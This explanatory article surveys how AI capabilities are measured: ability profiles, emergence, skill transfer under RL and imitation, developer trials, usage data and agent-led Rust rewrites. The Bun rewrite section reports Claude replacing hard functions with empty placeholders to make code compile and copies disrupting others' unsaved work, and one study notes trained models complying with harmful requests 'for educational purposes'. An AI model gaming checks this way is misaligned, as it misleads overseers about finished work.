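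The team's alternative, ADeLe, starts with a fixed list of 18 abilities and demands, such as attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. Every question gets a level for each, based on a written rubric. A question about a child's drug dose might require a high level of medical knowledge, a moderate level of arithmetic and almost no social understanding. Testing a model on many questions shows the level at which it starts to fail on each demand, and the resulting profile doesn't change when a competitor releases a new model.

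The team also used the rubric to compare what 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with what their questions required. None of the benchmarks scored above 40% on the team's measure of validity, and nine scored zero.

The strongest argument for ADeLe is that it predicts whether a model will answer an individual question correctly, which an overall index does not do. The researchers took pairs of questions, one that a model got right and one that it got wrong, and measured how often the profile gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For questions from unfamiliar tasks, the figure was between 73% and 85% for 15 models, with GPT-4o the highest. But the newest models in the study were from the time of o1, and experts had to decide which 18 dimensions to include. The researchers call for new versions to cover more powerful models and agents.

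### Uneven profiles

Both sides of this argument need to explain why models with excellent scores fail at things people find easy. Epoch's index can't reveal such failures because it measures how hard a test is for AI models, not for people. If every model does badly on a test that a child could pass, the index assigns the test a high difficulty.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models with people, using tests that psychologists designed for patients and volunteers. In one test, a token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player opens boxes until they find it. The token then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. The player loses points for opening a box that can't contain the token. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves.

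The models always had the record, but several of them dropped close to zero on the harder version when they saw the boxes as a picture. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information. People struggled mainly to remember, while the models struggled to use the information they were given. On text versions of the tests, the best models matched or beat the people. The study included only eleven people, too few for a precise comparison, and all the models were from 2025, but the gap between pictures and words was large and appeared in all three tests.

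Some models were also inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical runs. Gemini 3 Pro had a perfect score on that version every time, but on the harder one it averaged 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Haznitrama and colleagues think this points to a limit on consistency rather than a missing ability. In another test, players use feedback to work out whether to match cards by shape, color or number, and the rule changes without warning. When the weaker models saw the cards as pictures, they made most of their mistakes after finding the right rule. They drifted away from it or went back to a rule that the feedback had ruled out. An average over many benchmarks hides this variation, which matters a lot to someone relying on a single answer.

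### Sudden abilities

Some skills seem to appear all at once, which is surprising if ability rises smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many examples and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3 scored near zero, and scores rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters. This worried people who wanted to forecast dangerous skills, because they would get no warning from tests of small models.

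*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in scores as models grow usually come from the scoring rule. Suppose successively larger models get each digit of a five-digit answer right 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% of the time. If errors are independent and only a completely correct answer counts, the models score 3%, 17%, 59% and 95%. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models credit for nearly correct sums, the improvement looked gradual. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which requires an exact match.

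This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so a model that gets 95% of sums right is useful in a way that a predecessor scoring 17% wasn't. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that scores on several tests, including MMLU, stayed at the level of guessing until a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with gradual scoring.

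Epoch's formula allows for both smooth progress in capability and sudden jumps in test scores. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a steep slope of 0.4, a model at 140 scores 2% and a model at 160 scores 98%. Someone who saw only those two models would call the ability emergent. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fitted similar curves to public models and predicted several supposedly emergent results from weaker models' scores. Such a forecast needs at least a few models that score clearly above guessing, so it can't be made for a skill that no current model shows.

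## Training experiments on whether one skill carries over to another

Scores in coding and mathematics may rise together just because some models had more training in both. To test whether one skill carries over to another, researchers train two copies of a model with one difference, such as the share of code in the training text, and give both copies the same tests. If the copy trained on more code answers more questions about everyday life correctly, the code probably caused the improvement.

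However, it is hard to change only the amount of code. If both copies of the model are trained on the same amount of text, the one trained on more code must be trained on less of something else.

### Code in the pretraining data

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they pretrained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from zero to 100%. The table compares three of these models with the one trained on no code.

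| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | Gain roughly maintained | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

These are relative changes, so a 3.4% gain would raise a score of 50% to 51.7%. The loss of knowledge is not surprising, because each token of code replaced a token about history or geography.

The order of training also mattered. One model read 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of mostly ordinary text. It scored 8.8% higher in reasoning than a model that read 400 billion tokens of ordinary text, but its factual knowledge was about 14% worse by the paper's figures. A language model also compared the two models' answers to 200 open-ended requests. The model that started with code won 6.6 percentage points more often, but with so few requests that gap could easily be due to chance. Including code in a short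 final stage of pretraining had a similarly small effect. Against a model that skipped this stage, a model trained with code in the final stage won 52.3% of comparisons, and one trained without code in that stage won 48.2%.

Later studies found that the effect of training on code depends on the task. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) found that more code improved arithmetic and tasks with formally structured output, but could harm purely linguistic tasks and factual knowledge. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that, in models with a billion parameters, the share of code had a correlation of −0.94 with scores on HellaSwag, a test about everyday physical situations, and +0.51 with scores on a test about social situations.

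*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30% of the pretraining data and found that the amount of practice on a task detectably affected performance on that task in only 14 of 27 cases. The kinds of task that models learned best were not the ones that helped most with coding.

### Mathematics learned by imitation or by reward

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere. These models differed in many ways, so the researchers then trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems.

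One copy learned through supervised fine-tuning. A larger model solved the problems, the researchers kept the solutions with correct answers, and the copy learned to reproduce them token by token. Another copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
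| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics and planning. Imitation made the model worse at coding and following instructions, while reinforcement learning improved its coding and kept its ability to follow instructions.

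Some of these changes may reflect the format of the models' answers more than their knowledge or skill. HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no verdict, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% is probably failing to give its verdict in the expected form. That is a real fault, but easier to fix than lost knowledge. The base model's low planning score may have a similar cause.

The researchers also asked both copies to write a resignation email to a boss. They looked for tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, and found 14 in the email from the copy trained with rewards and 158 in the email from the copy trained by imitation. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are suited to working through a hard problem. The imitating copy had learned to use these words along with the mathematics, and used them in the email, where they didn't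 help.

### Why the reward did less damage

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it rarely pushes the model towards text it would never have written. In imitation, the model learns from someone else's text, which can differ from its own in wording and layout in ways unrelated to correctness.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how far training moves a model with a quantity called KL divergence. In one common form, it is

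KL = Σ p_new ln(p_new / p_old)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of each answer before and after training. Suppose a model has to name an even number, and it says "4" 40% of the time, "2" 10% of the time and something wrong the other 50%. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the balance between the right ones, the model says "4" 80% of the time and "2" 20%, and the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. If the model instead imitates a teacher that always says "2", it is also right every time, but the divergence is −ln 0.1, or 2.30.

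Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small network that had learned to recognize both digits and clothes. They trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones, then measured how much it forgot about clothes. The divergence from its old answers on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for language models. When they built a set of examples that kept the network as close as possible to its old answers, training it to imitate those examples caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The forgetting therefore comes from the choice of examples rather than from imitation itself.

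The length of training matters too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced Huan's finding after one pass through 20,480 worked solutions, then trained for seven more passes. Scores outside mathematics recovered and then rose above the starting point. Qwen3-14B rose from 37.5% to 55.1% in coding and from 64.2% to 68.9% in following instructions, while the smaller Qwen3-8B gained only about two points in each. Training on poor-quality solutions instead cut the 14B model's coding score to 20.4%. Models trained on the good solutions also became more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after writing that the answer was "for educational purposes".

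Reinforcement learning also usually gets more data than imitation, because it generates many attempts at each problem. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) reported that imitation carried over to other subjects about as well as reinforcement learning when both used the same total number of samples.

Reinforcement learning can also damage other skills. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) found that a model that reads images performed 7% worse on perception after training on reasoning rewards alone. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that, within the subject being trained, models stopped solving some problems they could solve earlier. Replaying old material during training reduced these losses.

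### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning clearly makes models give right answers more often, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training using pass@k, which coding tests use to measure success over many tries.

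Whether training appears to help can depend on how many tries the model gets at each problem. Suppose a model solves problem A on 5% of tries and problem B on 2% before training. After training, it solves A on 60% of tries and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single try has risen from 3.5% to 30%. With 256 tries at each problem, however, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

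Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems that include pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given one try, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made some existing solutions easier to find and others harder. In contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one widened the range of problems it could solve.

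A model with hundreds of tries might reach a right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposed counting a success only if the reasoning is also correct, and found that by this standard reinforcement learning does improve reasoning. The objection is fair, but luck can't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the original model's working on 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern also held for programs, which are very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

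Another reply is that greater reliability can amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that when a model gets better at single steps, it can complete long chains that it couldn't complete before. If a solution has 50 independent steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it has about a 0.4% chance of finishing at least once in 256 tries. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes in about one try out of 13.

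Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explained much of the disagreement by building models whose entire training they controlled. The models had 100 million parameters and learned from artificial arithmetic word problems, such as counting the animals in several zoos. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never improved the models' success within 128 tries on problems of that length. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could only occasionally solve, raised success within 128 tries on those problems and on longer ones, by as much as 42 percentage points.

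They also tested whether skill in one setting carried over to another, such as from zoos to schools. Reinforcement learning achieved this only if the pretraining data included the new setting. A 1% share of the data was enough, but 0.1% was too little.

A model needs to succeed occasionally because it learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same score. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by first having a model imitate a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability. They then used reinforcement learning, found the new limit and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, success over 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

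Cai's result supports Yue's finding about the usual method but not the idea of a fixed limit. A few dozen worked solutions from outside were enough for the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Because Cai's method combines imitation with reinforcement learning, the result can't show that rewards alone would have done the same.

### A few different words, and less variety

The change that reinforcement learning makes can be small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model that solved 10.0% of AIME problems on one try before this training and 19.3% after it. They had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the original model start with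 the word "Alright" recovered 35% on its own.

A few changed words can redirect a whole solution, since everything after them depends on them. The mixed solutions were nearly twice as long as the untrained model's. The result shows that the untrained model could do most of the writing but needed help at the points where a solution could go in different directions.

Training also reduced variety in the same experiment. In 16 solutions to a problem, the untrained model began in 15.6 different ways on average, and the trained model in 3.2. With 256 tries, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems and the mixture of the two solved 67.5%, so some of the lost variety had been useful. Sampling more randomly doesn't fully restore it. Yue and colleagues tried this with their own trained models, and the original models still solved more problems.

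This is often a good tradeoff for someone who needs one correct answer, but a worse one for a novelist who wants twenty different openings. These experiments measured variety in mathematics, though, not in fiction.

### Combining skills

A model that has learned two skills separately may still fail when a task needs both. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning on pairs of mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that combined the two.

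Training on problems that combine skills helps models solve longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became part of the next, and then tested models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after training on separate problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had already learned to imitate some two-part solutions. Without this imitation, the model made no progress, even though it had the individual skills.

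*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills more than training on separate skills improved performance on combined tasks. This matters for agents, because a model that can search a calendar and send an email may still fail to use what it found in the calendar when it writes the email.

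### Training for tasks without an answer key

Developers who want a model to write better letters and stories can train it in mathematics and hope the skill carries over, or they can find a way to reward good prose. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches by giving copies of Qwen3-4B the same amount of reinforcement learning with different prompts and rewards. The reward was either an answer check or a score from a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences.

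| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved chat performance on AlpacaEval, but only about half as much as training on chat. Changing the reward made little difference when the prompts were mathematics problems, which leave little room for style to vary. The full improvement required both open-ended requests and a reward for good responses to them.

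Chat training improved mathematics and coding almost as much as mathematical training did. The similar coding gains suggest a shared cause, possibly that each of these methods teaches a base model to answer requests. If so, the coding gains are weak evidence of a special link between mathematics and programming. In mathematics, though, Yin and colleagues found that most of the gain came from fewer reasoning errors rather than tidier answers.

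A language model judged the chat tests, so the scores may partly reflect preferences it shares with the reward model. The advantage of chat training on Arena-Hard remained after the researchers corrected for length and formatting. Neither test shows whether people would enjoy the model's fiction.

Developers can also give the judge a rubric, which for a complaint to a landlord might include stating the fault, giving dates and asking for a specific repair. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used rubrics to train a 27-billion-parameter model to write like an expert. The training distorted the model's style, including its sentence length, paragraphs and use of semicolons. When the researchers added rewards from simple programs that measured such features, the style moved back towards that of human writers and the rubric scores did not fall. The judge had evidently been giving high marks to prose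 with oddities that a reader might notice at once.

Other methods turn open-ended work into something a program can check. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, recast open-ended tasks as multiple-choice questions. Models trained this way averaged 3.29 points higher across seven open-ended benchmarks than models trained with a reward model. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turned summarizing and story writing into a game in which players vote on one another's hidden identities, so a program can check the votes even though there is no single correct story. It reports that the trained model's stories were better than the original model's on every quality it compared.

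These results show that training with rewards can improve open-ended answers on the tests researchers chose. The evidence from trained readers is still stronger for training by imitation, specifically fine-tuning on an author's complete books.

### From small open models to frontier models

The models in these experiments had between 100 million and 32 billion parameters. Each of Yin's main training runs took about three hours on eight graphics processors, while OpenAI reportedly used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Aryabumi and colleagues couldn't afford to test very large models but believe their findings should apply to them because they held at both sizes tested, according to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*. *The Magic Correlations* warns that findings about data mixtures at small scale may not extend to larger models. Results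 did differ between models in Ren's experiments, where the same worked solutions helped strong models in many subjects but gave weaker ones little or no benefit.

Many of the experiments also used Alibaba's Qwen models, which may already have been trained on the skill that seems to have carried over. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem by using artificial data, but they trained their models only on arithmetic stories.

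Positive results are easier to apply to frontier models than negative ones. If reinforcement learning can extend a small model's range under some conditions, it could also extend a large model's. When a short run on a small model fails to do so, a longer run with harder problems might still succeed, and Yue and colleagues left that question open. Frontier developers also train on many subjects at once, which should reduce the losses that Huan saw after training on mathematics alone. Some losses may remain, as the decline in GPT-5.2's writing suggests, though nobody outside OpenAI knows which change caused that decline.

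OpenAI's proofs of open problems don't settle the dispute either. To find out whether reinforcement learning made them possible, someone would have to give the base model hundreds of tries at the same problems, and only OpenAI can do that.

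## Field trials and records of everyday use

Outside a test, a person usually chooses the model's task, explains it, reads the result and decides whether to use it, so the outcome depends on that person as well as on the model. Researchers study such use through randomized trials and usage records. In a randomized trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so a difference in time or quality can show how AI affects people's work. Usage records show which tasks people choose to give a model. They are weaker evidence of ability, since people may ask for things a model does badly and never think to ask for things it does well.

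### Trials with early tools

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang reported an early trial of ChatGPT in professional writing. They had 453 college-educated professionals write short pieces, such as press releases and delicate emails, and gave a random half of them ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders from the same occupations scored their work about 18% higher. Most ChatGPT users said they had submitted its text unedited. The pieces took about half an hour or less and weren't for real clients, so the trial is good evidence about routine drafts but not about longer documents.

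The first coding trial also used a small task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a basic web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed, took about 71 minutes on average, while the others took 161.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that developers took 19% longer to complete real tasks when they were allowed to use AI. In their trial for METR, 16 developers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

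The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while its developer would have guessed 80. People's own estimates of the time they save are evidently a poor substitute for measuring it.

The results of the two coding trials can both be right, because they tested different kinds of work. Writing a web server is a standard exercise with no existing code to fit around, while someone who has maintained a project for five years can often make a change faster than they can explain it.

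### When developers won't work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, by which time many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates, in which a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
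| Ten of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR also considers the new results unreliable because some developers avoided working without AI. More developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without it, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

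Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 80% on the other five, or 45% overall. If the developer keeps the five tasks with the 80% saving out of a trial, the trial will show a saving of only 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The study had other problems besides selection. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also put people off. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

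METR collected data from 57 developers when it tried to repeat its study, so The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* goes too far in reporting that METR could not repeat it because developers refused to participate. But a trial that requires people to give up a tool does get harder to run as the tool improves. METR is considering making its experiments shorter, paying participants more, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would prevent developers from holding back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

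### Ten months of one agent's work

In May 2025, Microsoft began counting everything GitHub's coding agent attempted during ordinary work on dotnet/runtime, the millions of lines of code at the center of its .NET programming platform. Over ten months the agent opened 878 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Its success rate was 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for people.

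The two groups of changes aren't alike, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure a difference in skill. A programmer whose idea fails may drop it before proposing anything, while an agent's failed attempts stay on the record. People also choose which jobs to give the agent. They may pick easy ones, which would make its results look better, or long shots they wouldn't have tried themselves, which would make them look worse. Still, a report that includes the agent's failures is more useful than a list of its best work.

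### What people ask ChatGPT to do

The largest usage records come from the companies that sell the models. For its 2025 study, OpenAI used software to classify 1.58 million messages that adults with consumer accounts sent between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. The company released newer figures in October 2026.

| Kind of request | June 2025, from the 2025 study | 2026, from the newer figures |
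|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 24% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 24% | About 20% |
| Coding | 4.2% | 4.6% |

The first column comes from *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary by the United Nations University (UNU). The second combines figures from Rijo (2026), *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, and Southern (2026), *ChatGPT Data*. Comparing the two columns row by row would be a mistake. Rijo reports that coding's share fell in the newer figures, although it seems to rise slightly between the columns. Southern also notes that the growth in information seeking is smaller than in the earlier data.

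Writing's share of messages fell in both series, from 36% to 24% in the older one and from 34% to 21% in the newer one. The poor prose of GPT-5.2 can't explain most of the decline in the older series, which came before OpenAI released even GPT-5. The amount of writing can also grow while its share falls. If people sent 100 messages in 2024 and 300 in 2026, the number of writing messages would have grown from 34 to more than 60.

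Coding looks like a niche use in OpenAI's figures partly because programmers have moved elsewhere. The figures cover individual ChatGPT plans and exclude companies' agents. METR mentions an estimate that Claude Code writes about 4% of changes saved on GitHub. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of usage studies, put computing and mathematical work at 36% of Claude conversations in September 2025. The two companies' models differed much less in coding ability than in how much they were used for coding, so the difference in use mostly reflects who their customers were.

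Mathematics and planning are harder to find in the records. Calculation made up about 3% of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study, but a pupil's request for help with algebra would probably count as tutoring, which made up roughly 10%. Planning has no category of its own. A request for help choosing a route through Portugal may count as practical guidance, while an agent's planning would appear as part of a coding job.

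Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* project collected 3.4 million conversations from Americans who agreed to share them, providing a check on OpenAI's findings that doesn't rely on the company's own sampling. Health was the largest of 28 subjects, at one conversation in ten. But subjects can be a better guide to people's lives than to what a model does for them. A request to draft a letter to a hospital, for example, could be counted as health in this study and as writing in OpenAI's. The participants were also volunteers, who may be less concerned about privacy than other users.

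In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart reports that Epoch AI has built a tool for exploring ChatGPT use from the metadata of 8.3 million messages, and that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. More frequent use is good evidence that people find the models worth returning to, but they may be returning for simple tasks, such as finding recipes.

### How much people hand over whole

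OpenAI also sorted the 2025 messages by purpose. About 49% asked for information or advice, and 40% asked ChatGPT to do something, such as draft a text, make a plan or write code. The rest were mostly personal expression. The share that asked for a whole task was probably well below 40%, because in more than half of all writing requests a person had already done much of the work and gave ChatGPT an existing text to edit, critique or translate.

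Anthropic's September 2025 study came closer to measuring delegation. It found that the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a complete task with little further discussion had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, 77% of use followed an automation pattern. Neither figure measures how often the result was good enough to keep. A user who leaves after one instruction may be satisfied or may have given up.

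Consumer use has moved away from paid work. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that work made up 51.6% of consumer requests at the start of OpenAI's newer series. Models became far better at professional tasks over this period, so the share of requests that are for work can fall even as models get better at doing it.

### Two rewrites

Reports on individual projects describe delegation in much more detail. In 2026, two teams published long accounts of having agents translate a large working program into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors.

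| | Bun | GitHub Copilot's agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Size in Rust | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days until the new code replaced the old | About 14.5 weeks |
| Model charges | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Human work | One engineer, supervising for most of the 11 days | About three weeks of one engineer's time, plus teammates' work |
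| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time |

Bun runs and packages JavaScript programs. Many of its crashes came from code that used memory after releasing it or released it twice. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an early version of Claude Fable 5 to replace all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code with Rust.

He first spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for translating code from one language to the other, then tried them on three files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on 1,448 files. One copy translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, so they were less likely to repeat the first copy's mistakes.

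Sumner spent most of his time watching the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. Within minutes of starting the full run, some copies of Claude were disrupting others' unsaved changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the difficult functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

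He merged the new version once it had passed Bun's whole test suite on six platforms, with no test skipped or deleted. The suite makes over a million checks, but users and developers later found 19 things that the rewrite had broken. In one case, a line that checked for an error also added a file to a list. The line looked almost identical in both languages, but Zig always ran it, while Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program, so the file was never added.

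The 11 days also don't cover the whole project. Eight weeks after the merge, Bun still had no stable release in Rust, though Anthropic had been using the new code in Claude Code since June.

GitHub used Copilot to rewrite in Rust the software that runs Copilot's sessions, tools and calls to models. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led the project and wrote *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). The team wanted other programs to be able to run Copilot within their own process instead of starting a separate one. They replaced one component at a time and kept releasing new versions to users throughout. The replacement took 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

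GitHub advertised this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers the claim true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. No person read all 800,000 lines. In GitHub's benchmarks the new version ran 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one in a separate process, and 6 to 21 times as fast inside another program.

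Sumner estimated that the work would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, and Toub estimated a year or two for a whole team. METR's 2025 trial is a reason to treat such estimates with caution, but even a large error here would leave a large saving. The value of that saving is harder to judge, because Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the rewrite. The agents made the project practical, but they didn't free three engineers for a year of other work.

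### Why an existing program helps

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that rewrites suit agents because the old program serves as the specification. Nobody has to decide what a button should do, because the old program already defines it. Bun was also easier to rewrite because its developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so the same tests worked whether Bun itself was in Zig or Rust. Each test failure gave an agent a specific problem to fix, as did each of the roughly 16,000 compiler errors that came before the tests.

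A developer of the Ladybird web browser used an even stricter check, requiring 25,000 lines of translated Rust to produce output byte-for-byte identical to the original's (quoted in Willison, 2026). The port took about two weeks and hundreds of small prompts.

But the old program is an incomplete specification. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss its hidden behavior, and the check that also added a file to a list is one example. Access to the source code also matters, since none of the models tested on ProgramBench, which hides the code, fully reproduced a program.

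Agents can also build large programs from scratch. OpenAI describes a project that started with no human-written code and reached about a million lines in five months, with three engineers directing the agents. That is about 15 engineer-months, far more than for a rewrite of similar size. The agents initially used GPT-5, an older model than Sumner's, so the difference is not due only to the kind of work. But the three engineers also had to decide what the program should do, and they had no old version to check it against.

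### Which projects get reported

While the Bun experiment was still under way, Sumner wrote on the forum Hacker News that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", in a comment that legerdemain later reposted. If he had thrown it out, he would have had much less reason to write a long article with charts. Nobody has published a count of failed rewrites. If 20 teams attempt a rewrite and only the five that succeed write about it, readers see a perfect record when the real success rate is 25%.

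The publishers also had a commercial interest, since Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude, and GitHub sells Copilot. Their accounts are still strong evidence that agents can do this work under good conditions, because both programs are in use and Bun's code is public. But readers can infer little from them about how often another company would succeed with an ordinary program, fewer tests and an engineer who didn't create the original.

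Price and habit affect what people try. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic's staff don't pay for their tokens, so Sumner could run 64 copies of Claude on a project he half expected to abandon. Employers can also increase use without getting more work done. The Next Web reports that Amazon dropped a leaderboard of employees' token use and that Uber spent its AI budget in four months.

Prices are falling fast enough to change these records even if the models don't improve. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, the model charges for a rewrite would fall from $120,000 to about $9,000 in a year, and many more teams would try one.
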